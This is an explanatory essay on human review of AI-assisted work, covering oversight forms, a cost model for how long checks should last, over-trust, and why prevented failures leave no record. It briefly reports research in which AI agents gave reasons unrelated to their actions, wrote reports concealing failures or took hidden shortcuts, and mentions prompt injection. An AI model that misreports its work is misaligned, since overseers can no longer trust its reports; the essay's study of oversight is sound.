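# Human review of AI-assisted work, and why its value tends to be noticed only after a major incident

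## What human review of AI-assisted work is and what is claimed about it

In human review of AI-assisted work, a person checks something an AI system has written, recommended or done, and has the power to change or stop it. The check may come before or after the work takes effect. Examples include a lawyer looking up the cases in a chatbot's draft, a programmer reading an AI-written code change before adding it to a product, and a consultant going through a generated report before the client sees it. Vendors tell users to make such checks, many employers require them, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for systems it classes as high-risk. Policy documents usually call human review "human oversight" or "the human in the loop".

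Those names cover many different arrangements. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition from a 2025 research seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when their judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, rather than by hours spent or forms signed. Much of the disagreement about the value of review begins with the difficulty of counting harm that never happened.

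### The forms that review takes

The most familiar form of human review is approval before release. For example, a junior lawyer has a language model draft a court filing, and a partner signs it only after opening each cited case to confirm that it exists and supports the point. An organisation has a sign-off rule if it makes this approval compulsory and names the person who must give it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call that person a gate because the process cannot produce an output without them. They count a compulsory endorsement as a gate even when it has become routine, so calling someone a gate does not mean that they check the output.

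Some AI systems, known as agents, do more than draft. They break a goal into steps and carry the steps out, editing files or running commands as they go. An agent at work on a code change may stop to ask whether it may delete a folder or install a package, and a request like that, for permission to take one specific action, is an approval prompt. It is a very small gate: the programmer sees a single command and has to work out what it will do within a much longer plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Since August 2026 an automated check has answered most of its prompts by default on individual and team plans.)

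The same programmer could let the agent work and watch it, ready to interrupt. Baum and Laux call this a switch, meaning that the work goes ahead unless somebody acts. Claude Code users seem to move toward this approach as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a loss of interest in overseeing it. That is plausible, though not every interruption catches an error. In 17% of interruptions, the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

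Some reviewers check a sample of the work after it has been released. A consultancy might send out AI-assisted client reports after a light check, then have a senior analyst pick twenty each month and trace every figure to its source. The clients already have those reports, but the firm can still change the next batch by altering the instructions, the tool or the earlier checks. If the firm instead held each week's reports for a Friday check, that would count as review before release on Baum and Laux's account, because the reviewer could act before the work took effect. Checks after release can also cover how the work was done. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, followed a computational biology laboratory whose members went back over the logs of agents' work and found that some results that had looked complete rested on shortcuts or misaligned data.

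Each form of review has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest control, which turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on sustained vigilance, while a review of aggregate results can handle any volume but detects harm to an individual late. The same source recommends layering them according to the stakes. Software teams often end up doing something similar anyway, with prompts while the agent works, a colleague's review before the merge, and an audit some months later.

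### What a reviewer needs

Adding a person to a workflow doesn't guarantee that the work gets checked. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes auditing her own approval queue and finding that it could not stop anything, because missing components let scripts bypass the point where they should have waited for a human decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The framework is conceptual, and Jarmak points out that the paper does not test it empirically. In an office, the conditions roughly mean that a reviewer has the authority to reject work, information that does not come only from the AI, enough time, and the competence and will to use them.

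The condition about information requires the reviewer to have a source other than the AI itself. A lawyer who asks the chatbot whether its cases are real still has only one source. Agents' reports on their own work have the same weakness. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They require that the human can "independently see into the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) similarly argues that a person can assess a system only if their judgment is at least partly independent of it. Jarmak tests the explanations that AI systems attach to their work by asking what the reviewer can now check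 that was impossible or impractical to check before. If the answer is nothing, the explanation may help the reviewer navigate the work, but it isn't evidence that the work is sound.

Reviewers can lack authority in less obvious ways than in Jarmak's queue. Passi and Singh argue that companies often rely on users for safety without giving them the means to supervise, so users take the blame for failures that other people's decisions helped cause. In their example, a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

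### Why AI output is awkward to check

People have long checked each other's work, and much of this would also apply to a trainee's draft, but AI output differs in a couple of ways.

AI output reads well whether or not it is right. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. This is risky in a court filing, because an invented case can be formatted just like a real one. Code has a related problem. Jarmak reports a laboratory study of 28 developers who could not reliably recognise machine-written code. When the experimenters told them which code was machine-written, they searched and verified more and made better repairs, but their mental load was heavier.

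Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* describes staff who use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often in a field they don't know, and pass it to an expert who needs hours to read and correct it. They estimate that the author of an advanced draft once did about 80% of the total work and the reviewer 20%, and that the author now does less than 20%. Some reviewers cope by letting work through, while others burn out and leave. Tate and Yang worry that the juniors who replace them will be readier to trust the output and sign it off. The figures are rough, since they draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, but they indicate a shortage of review capacity, meaning reviewer time at the depth the work requires.

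How serious this problem is depends on the kind of work. A compiler rejects some programming mistakes with no human effort, and a programmer can also run tests, although these cover only what they were written to check. A strategy report has few equivalents, so someone has to check it by hand, for example by finding the source of a figure.

### The claim, and what would make it true

The popular version of the claim is that nobody appreciates human review until something goes badly wrong without it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes at length, applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance to AI: organisations that get away with ignoring a safety rule come to treat the lapse as normal. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable AI output trigger consequential actions, and because this usually goes well, they relax or drop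 human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time". Willison worries that nobody will care until an attack does headline-grabbing economic harm. Both are writing mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Applying the argument to ordinary mistakes in reports and filings goes beyond that subject, though it is a natural extension.

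Three separate statements are packed into the claim:

1. Human review prevents costly failures.
2. Organisations undervalue it while nothing fails.
3. A major incident corrects the valuation.

Any of them could be false while the others hold.

The claim that human review prevents costly failures is easier to illustrate than to establish. *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, retells how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of five incoming American missiles was false. The article cautions against building much on a sample of one, and adds that nobody knows how often the warning systems correctly stayed silent. This complicates the argument that the value of human review goes unnoticed, because the machine's uneventful successes go uncounted too, while some rescues by humans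 are famous.

Numbers from routine work are better evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time. The radiologists were right in nearly nine out of ten of these roughly 640 disagreements. Hundreds of confirmed blood clots would have gone undetected if the tool had worked alone. The override figures leave out any clot that both the tool and the radiologist missed, so they can't be used to calculate review's detection rate, the share of existing errors that it finds.

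The claim that review is undervalued is the hardest of the three statements to assess, because it presupposes a true value, which depends on how often the AI errs, how many of the errors a reviewer finds, and how much harm each missed error does. A company that cuts review as its AI improves may be right. Undervaluation is still plausible, because the time spent on review is visible immediately, while the consequences of skipping it appear later. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines one analyst who spends 34 minutes on an AI-assisted brief and fixes two wrong figures, and another who likes the draft and finishes in six. The second looks faster, but the 28 minutes saved become work for whoever finds the errors later. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* adds that when incentives ignore the real cost of vigilance, organisations either lose oversight or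 overpay for it. The popular claim leaves out the possibility of overpaying.

An incident here means an escaped defect (an error that reached use because review missed it or nobody reviewed it) whose harm was large enough for people to notice and investigate. An incident changes how people feel about review, but it doesn't necessarily make their valuation of it accurate. For example, a law firm that discovers an invented case in one of its filings might start checking citations but keep ignoring misread contracts, or it might require sign-off on everything, including work where errors are rare and harmless.

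### The rival explanation

Perhaps people think little of human review because, as practised, it finds few problems and so has little benefit for them to overlook. There is reasonably good evidence for this view. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of its approval prompts, and that paid testers, working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Jarmak summarises a 2022 study in which Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Jarmak doubts that this conclusion fully applies to code review, where the reviewer can see the exact change and run it.

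Approval rates alone don't show whether review works. The radiologists overrode their tool in about 2% of cases and Claude Code's users reject about 3% of prompts, yet the radiologists' figure supports review and the programmers' figure counts against it. The two cases can be told apart because somebody knew the right answers. Follow-up showed which scans contained clots, and the dangerous command was a seeded error, a mistake that experimenters plant to see whether reviewers find it. A 97% approval rate could come from careful people looking at safe commands, but the 13.6% figure could not, because the command in that test was known to be dangerous.

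The most useful evidence is how often reviewers catch errors during a period when nothing has gone wrong, together with whether the organisation keeps or cuts its reviewers. If organisations cut review that demonstrably finds expensive errors, that supports the popular claim. If they mainly cut checks that miss nearly all errors, the rival explanation looks better, and the managers' decisions look sensible.

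Each explanation can produce the other. A firm that thinks review is worthless gives its reviewers forty reports a day, they find nothing, and the firm concludes that it was right. A low detection rate under those conditions is weak evidence of what the same people could find with an afternoon and the source documents. To separate the two explanations, the firm can give reviewers the time, independent information and power to refuse that they lacked, then measure detection again. A large rise would mean that review was a useful check the firm had failed to support. If detection barely moved, the reviewers were probably never going to catch those errors, and requiring more of them to sign after the next incident would not help much either.

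## How much a check is worth

A reviewer who spends an afternoon with the source documents may find errors that a rushed reviewer would miss. Lijo uses a small model to weigh the errors found against the time spent checking. A firm can use the model to work out how long a check should last and when to stop checking altogether.

### Time saved and errors let through

Two of Lijo's measures don't require a model. Time saved is one minus the ratio of the average time a task takes with AI to the average time it takes without. Both times run until the worker hands over the finished piece, so they include checking. Excess escaped defects is the share of finished pieces with a defect when people use AI, minus the share when they don't. To measure it, an auditor has to check both sets without knowing which is which. The result can be negative, since AI sometimes catches mistakes that people would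 have made.

If AI makes work faster but worse, somebody has to decide how many minutes a defect is worth. Lijo declines to choose a figure and calculates the price at which the decision flips, called the break-even defect cost:

minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

Lijo takes one example from an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task they had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The AI therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 wrong answers, so it saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo each extra wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade.

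Checking also limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an attempt at it. GPT-5 drafted in under five minutes. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most about 3.6 times faster, even if no drafts need fixing. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, similarly argues that a tool is worth using under full review when checking costs much less than producing the work, as in extracting fields from documents, but not when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision.

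### How long a check should last

In Lijo's base example, a reviewer takes κ = 5 minutes on average to find a defect when there is one, and R = 10 minutes to repair it. An escaped defect takes c = 600 minutes to deal with later. Suppose the error rate q is 10%, so one draft in ten has a defect. Without a check, the expected time spent dealing with defects later is 10% of 600, or 60 minutes per draft.

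The chance that a reviewer finds an existing defect within V minutes follows a detection curve:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

This curve assumes that every further moment of looking has the same small chance of exposing the defect, however long the reviewer has already looked. With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The expected cost of a draft is the checking time, plus repairs to the defects found, plus the later cost of those missed:

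V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

The best length comes from comparing one more minute of checking with what it is likely to save. Each defect found saves c − R = 590 minutes. At the start, the reviewer finds defects at a rate of about 2% per minute (10% divided by 5), so checking returns about 11.8 minutes for each minute spent. The return then shrinks, because a defect that was there has probably already turned up. It reaches one minute for one minute when the chance that the draft still hides a defect has fallen to

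q† = κ / (c − R) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85%

Getting down from 10% to 0.85% takes

κ ln(q/q†) = 5 × ln(11.8) ≈ 12.3 minutes

A check of that length finds about 92% of defects. The expected time per draft is then 18.3 minutes, made up of 12.3 for checking, 0.9 for repair and 5.1 for defects that escape. An unchecked draft takes 60, so the check saves nearly 42 minutes. A longer check would save less. With a half-hour check the total is 31 minutes, and with an hour-long check it is slightly more than with no check.

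If the error rate is below q† to begin with, even the first minute costs more than it returns, and the reviewer should let the draft go. Here is the same calculation for other error rates, with costs in minutes per draft:

| Error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect | Expected cost with best check | Expected cost unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 25.8 | 180 |
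| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 3 | 3 |

Surprisingly, as the escaped-defects column shows, a well-calibrated checker (one who knows the true error rate) lets defects through at the same rate whether the AI errs in 30% of drafts or in 1%. The checks get shorter as the AI improves, but the finished work has no fewer defects until the error rate drops below q†. So a manager who buys a better model and sees just as many errors reach clients can't conclude that the reviewers have become careless.

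Making defects easier to find reduces the number that escape. If a link beside every figure halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best check would take about 8 minutes and the escape rate would halve to 0.42%.

The table also partly supports managers who cut review. At an error rate of 1%, the best check saves only about four seconds per draft. A firm that kept its twelve-minute check after the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 1% would spend about 13 minutes per draft in total to avoid an expected loss of 6 minutes.

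### What over-trust costs

A reviewer has to choose the length of a check using a belief about the error rate, and the belief may be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the reviewer thinks it is 1%. The formula then recommends less than a minute of checking, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect where 0.85% would have. Lijo shows that a reviewer who believes the AI errs m times less often than it does raises the expected cost of a draft by

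κ(m − 1 − ln m)

as long as the reviewer still checks a little. For m = 10 this comes to 33.5 minutes.

The over-trusting reviewer spends 12.3 fewer minutes checking and repairing, but the extra defects that escape add 45.8 minutes later. On a time sheet, this loss looks like a saving, as it did for Lijo's analyst who finished a brief in six minutes.

Trusting the AI too little does less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who overestimates its error rate tenfold wastes about 7 minutes per draft, roughly a fifth of the loss from underestimating it tenfold.

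### When checking can stop

In the example, checking should stop once the error rate is below 0.85%, but someone has to establish that it is. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule. If the true rate were 0.85% or higher, there would be less than a 5% chance that 352 randomly chosen drafts would all be clean, so 352 clean audits in a row justify stopping with 95% confidence. For a different threshold q†, the number of audits needed is about 3/q†.

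A firm that produces three such briefs a week would need more than two years to audit 352 drafts, and the result would apply only to that kind of task. The audits also have to be thorough. The twelve-minute check misses about one defect in twelve, so a firm relying on it would need about 385 clean results. Even a good AI can easily fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, low enough to leave unchecked, would produce 352 drafts without a defect only about 17% of the time. A couple of years without complaints can't replace the audits, because nobody checked those drafts for defects.

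Factories have faced the same decision. Papadakis, an inspection specialist in manufacturing, applied a criterion from the statistician W. E. Deming that calls for inspecting either every item or none, depending on the costs and the share of defective items. The aim was to improve each process until full inspection could end. In several cases, full inspection was still necessary after a long time and had to continue indefinitely.

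### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model without human participants, using AI reviewers to check AI drafts. Each draft was a brief with nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data was collected. Some drafts contained one seeded error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as ten hours, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

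When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts, but in 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three in four reviews. At 5%, it made all nine in just over half, and from 10% upwards it made all nine every time. Partial checks would have caught some errors, since in a separate test one lookup caught 32% of the seeded errors and three caught 48%. Because nine lookups caught all of them, the experiment could not show escapes levelling off at q†.

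Lijo tested over-trust by telling the reviewer that 40 drafts had an error rate of 3%, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the true rate for the same drafts, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the prompt, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole effect came from looking less. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

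This is good evidence about one AI model whose prompt stated its costs, and it partly tests whether the model does the arithmetic it is given. Lijo set the hypotheses before the main run but did not file them with an outside registry.

In one case, review wasn't worth its cost, though it took an audit to find that out. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet check Haiku's work cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long, and Sonnet corrected nothing. With no errors in 140 briefs, Haiku's error rate is below 2.1% at 95% confidence, which is less than the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worth its cost.

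The nearest evidence on people comes from radiology. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, reanalysed two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists. The radiologists read sets of 30 chest images, half of them abnormal, after being told that 30%, 50% or 73% were abnormal. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 30%, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%. People evidently search longer when they expect to find more. The increase slowed at the higher rates, roughly following a logarithm, but three points per study are too few to confirm a formula.

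### Does checking follow the curve?

The mathematics behind the model comes from hunting submarines. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the field to Bernard Koopman and colleagues in a US Navy research group during the Second World War. The exponential curve appears in Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957), in his solution to the problem of dividing search effort between places. Lijo's stopping rule is the simplest case of that solution, with only one place to search. In inspection engineering, *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balanced the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors before Lijo did.

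The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains where the curve comes from. An aircraft flies over an area at random, and each short stretch of its path has a small, independent chance of passing over the target. Multiplying the chances of missing on every stretch gives the exponential curve. With enough flying to cover the area once, random search finds the target 63% of the time, because the path crosses some patches twice and misses others. Evenly spaced parallel sweeps with a perfect sensor would find it every time. Koopman expected real searches to fall between these extremes.

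A reviewer who skims a brief in no particular order is close to the random case, while one who checks each figure in turn against the filing is closer to the parallel sweeps. Suppose, in the worked example, that one orderly pass takes 5 minutes and exposes every defect. The expected time per draft then falls from 18.3 minutes to 6, and no defects escape. The threshold is still 0.85%, because the first minute of review is worth as much as before. But the benefit no longer shrinks with each minute, so above the threshold the reviewer should finish the pass, which is the all-or-nothing rule from Papadakis's factories. Unlike the threshold, the constant escape rate therefore depends on the search being haphazard.

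Human searches sometimes follow the exponential. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, Lee, Man and Chan (2019) had 28 students search for an X among 1,500 other letters. An exponential fitted their search times well (R² = 0.946), though the fitted curve starts only after nearly a minute. The curve describes successful searches, so we can learn little from it about targets that people never found.

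There is more evidence for the broader claim that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* found similar trade-offs between speed and accuracy in seven studies, whatever the product. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the time they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

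Some defects may not turn up however long the reviewer looks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71. All of them missed the same seven errors, which were places where Litvak had deleted information, so there was nothing wrong on the page to notice. If 7% of defects in the worked example were undetectable like this, then at an error rate of 10%, about 1.5% of drafts would go out with an undetectable defect. That share would fall as the AI improved, so a better model would still lead to cleaner work.

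Defects also differ in how hard they are to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that most AI reviewers detected more of the planted errors as the errors went from subtle to blatant, so a single κ is at best an average. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic formula for checking time no longer held, but over-trust still never made the work slower or reduced its defects. The direction of the over-trust result is therefore safer to rely on than the 33.5-minute figure.

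### More than one defect

The model allows at most one defect per draft, which may be fair for a one-page brief but not for a fifty-page report. People who find one problem tend to miss the next. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than fifty years of research on this effect, which appears in both radiology and laboratory searches. One explanation is that people stop looking too soon after a success. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier tests of this idea gave mixed results, and reports evidence for it from a task with faint faces hidden in natural scenes. A reviewer who corrects one wrong figure and then signs off may have missed another, and Lijo's formulas leave out the resulting loss.

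### What a missed error costs, and who pays

The downstream cost c is probably the hardest number to supply. Lijo doesn't measure it, and it can vary enormously. In *True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming*, Berry shows charts in which fixing a software fault during maintenance costs up to 200 times as much as fixing it at the requirements stage. Those figures cover only the repair, not harm to users.

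In the worked example, whether to check at all depends on c. If an escaped defect loses the firm 60 minutes, q† rises to 10% and the draft isn't worth checking. If it loses the firm 6,000 minutes, the best check lasts about 24 minutes, and the firm needs about 3,600 clean audits before it can stop. Managers who disagree only about c could therefore reasonably run very different reviews.

The reviewer and the firm may also lose different amounts from the same failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to verify the result. In its illustration, the worker loses 6 units from a failure and the institution loses 12. The paper shows that a worker with no bias or mistaken belief about the AI can still rationally verify less than the institution would want. A small difference in checking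 ability may be enough to tip a worker from verifying to not verifying.

Experiments summarised by Jarmak suggest that people engage more with checking when it takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more salient. Suppose that in the worked example an escaped defect takes up an hour of the reviewer's time in awkward emails, while the firm and its client lose the other nine hours. The reviewer's own threshold is then 10%, so it is sensible for them to skip the check, and the expected loss per draft is 60 minutes when it could have been 18.

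## Why prevented failures leave no record

Even a firm that bears the full cost of its own errors can undervalue checking, because managers rarely see what a check saved. In the worked example, the reviewer records the twelve minutes spent checking a draft on a time sheet. Nobody records the 42 minutes that the check saves on an average draft, because they are the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

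### Failures that never happened

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb imagines a legislator who gets a law passed requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every airliner. The law takes effect on 10 September 2001 and prevents the next day's attacks. Airlines resent the expense and crews resent the inconvenience. Voters see a costly rule with no apparent purpose and may well vote the legislator out. The legislator then retires and dies believing the law achieved nothing.

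Readers of Taleb's story know about the attack, but nobody inside the story does, and the voters would make the same complaint if the doors had prevented nothing. To judge the law, they would need to know what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). The story also leaves out the harm that a precaution can occasionally do. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Anyone who judged locked doors only by known events would count the deaths they helped make possible but not those they prevented.

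The psychologist Karl Weick calls reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people must keep making small corrections for nothing to go wrong. Air traffic controllers, one of his examples in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), adjust the paths of aircraft all day without passengers noticing. Weick points out that people in such systems don't know how many mistakes they could have made but didn't, so they have only a rough idea of how reliable they are or why. Similarly, a client who receives a fifty-page report with no wrong figures can't tell whether the AI made no mistakes or a reviewer corrected them.

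The reviewer knows more than Taleb's legislator did, having at least seen the six wrong figures. But nobody sees what would have happened if those figures had reached the client. The client might have spotted them and asked for a new copy, or might have bought the wrong company. The reviewer can log the errors but not the harm they would have caused.

People still disagree about how much of the software repair work before the year 2000 was necessary, because prevented failures leave no record. Many older programs stored years as two digits and so could confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing such code. January 2000 passed with few serious failures, and many people concluded that the danger had been a false alarm. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), argues that much of the effort was excessive, partly because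 countries and small organisations that had prepared little also had few serious problems. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led a large consultancy's work on the problem, argued in the Guardian in 2019 that the danger was real and that January was quiet because of the repairs.

The faults certainly existed, because engineers could set a test machine's clock forward and watch a program fail. Some were missed, and in 2000 a hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results because its program miscalculated their ages. But many other faults would only have printed a wrong date on an invoice, and someone could have fixed those in January. The comparison with less prepared countries is also imperfect, because they often depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. The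 lack of serious trouble that January is poor evidence for either view, but it seems likely that critical systems needed the work and that Quiggin is right about a good deal of the rest.

### Rare losses and short records

In the worked example, an escaped defect takes up 600 minutes on average. Suppose that 99% of defects are harmless and the other 1% are ruinous, taking up 60,000 minutes (1,000 hours) each. The average is still 600 minutes. Since one draft in ten has a defect, one in a thousand has a ruinous one.

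A team then releases 500 drafts without checking them. It saves about 13 minutes of checking and repair per draft, or 110 hours in total. It also adds about 458 hours of expected loss, because the best check would have found 92% of the defects. But the chance that none of the 500 drafts contains a ruinous defect is

0.999^500 ≈ 61%

Here is how the team compares with one that checks every draft for the best length of time:

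| Over 500 drafts | Best check | No check |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on checking and repair | 110 hours | 0 hours |
| Expected later loss | 42 hours | 500 hours |
| Chance that no ruinous defect escapes | 96% | 61% |

More often than not, the team that skips its checks ends the period 110 hours ahead with no incident. A manager comparing the two teams will probably see that both have clean records and that the team without checks spent less time. If every defect instead caused exactly 600 minutes of lost time, the expected loss would be the same, but the unchecked team would have about 50 defects and would notice the problem within the first few dozen drafts.

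The careful team's records do little to show that its review was worthwhile. Its reviewers find about 46 defects, and there is a 63% chance that none of them is ruinous. If the manager asks what the 110 hours achieved, the team can usually list only corrected mistakes that would have done no harm.

Releasing 500 unchecked drafts without a disaster should reassure the manager a little. Suppose the manager initially thinks it equally likely that 1% or 0.1% of defects are ruinous. The chance of no disaster in 500 drafts is 61% in the more dangerous case and 95% in the safer one. By Bayes' rule, the manager should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 39%, which is a weak reason to stop checking. Even in the dangerous case, the team would need to release about 3,000 unchecked drafts to have a 95% chance of releasing at least one ruinous defect, which would take 19 years at three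 drafts a week.

The calculation assumes that ruinous defects are as easy to find as harmless ones and that errors in one draft are independent of errors in the others. The second assumption is doubtful for AI-assisted work, because one faulty template or prompt can put the same mistake into every draft. If the average loss stays the same, errors that occur together make a clean record more likely and the eventual failure worse.

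In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) described pairs of gambles to some participants, with all the probabilities. Other participants had only the short record they built by pressing two buttons, each of which drew outcomes from one of the gambles. They could sample for as long as they liked before making the one choice that counted. In one pair, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a little like doing a check or skipping it. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the description chose it, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

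The participants who sampled typically drew about 15 outcomes across the two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from the risky gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Many participants therefore chose sensibly given what they had seen. Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the data and argued that this sampling error explained the result without any special tendency to neglect rare events. A meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between description and experience. Some of the gap remained even when there was almost no sampling error, and its size depended on the kind of gamble.

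If small samples are most of the problem, a firm can reduce it by pooling records. Suppose fifty teams each release 500 unchecked drafts. About thirty teams will see no disaster and may reasonably feel that checking wastes time, but the firm as a whole will have had about 25 disasters. The experiments probably understate the difficulty for a single team, because each draw in a laboratory takes a few seconds, while a manager may wait months to learn how a report turned out.

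### Who gets the credit

An error that reaches a client gives somebody the chance to be seen fixing it. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, took their title from an engineer at a car company. They had carried out more than a dozen case studies of attempts to improve how firms work, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and wanted to explain why so few of these attempts lasted. Their explanation begins with the gap between the output that managers want and the output they get. Four feedback loops act on it:

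- In the Work Harder loop, managers press people to put in more hours. Output rises at once and stays up only while the extra hours continue.
- In the Work Smarter loop, people spend time on training, maintenance or the causes of defects. Output rises after a delay, sometimes of years, but every later hour of work then produces more.
- In the Shortcuts loop, people under pressure take time from improvement and spend it on production. Output rises at once because machines and procedures take a while to deteriorate.
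- The Reinvestment loop amplifies whatever is already happening. Better processes narrow the gap and free time for further improvement. Worse processes widen it, and people spend the time they had for improvement trying to catch up.

Together, the Shortcuts and Reinvestment loops create what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap. A factory that puts off maintenance produces more for a while. Then machines begin to fail, the gap between actual and desired output widens, and the staff have even less time for maintenance.

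Managers can easily learn the wrong lesson during the grace period. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers pressure each worker for six more productive hours a week. Workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see six extra hours and conclude that pressure works three times as well as it does. When output falls months later, they don't connect it to the earlier pressure, so they blame the workers and apply more. Meanwhile the firm promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and those people tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman about getting ahead by being this kind of hero.

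The interviews, company records and simulation show how sensible managers could end up in the trap, but not how often they do. The paper also applies less directly to human review than its title suggests. A reviewer who corrects the same wrong exchange rate every Monday is doing rework, which on Repenning and Sterman's account is closer to working harder than to working smarter. Working smarter would mean fixing the template. The person who does that may get even less credit than the reviewer, who can at least show a marked-up draft, while the partner who flies out to calm an angry client gets the most.

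Much more data exists on how voters give credit. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal disaster spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their model related changes in a county's vote to changes in federal disaster spending there over the three years before each election, while allowing for lasting differences between counties and for the national result.

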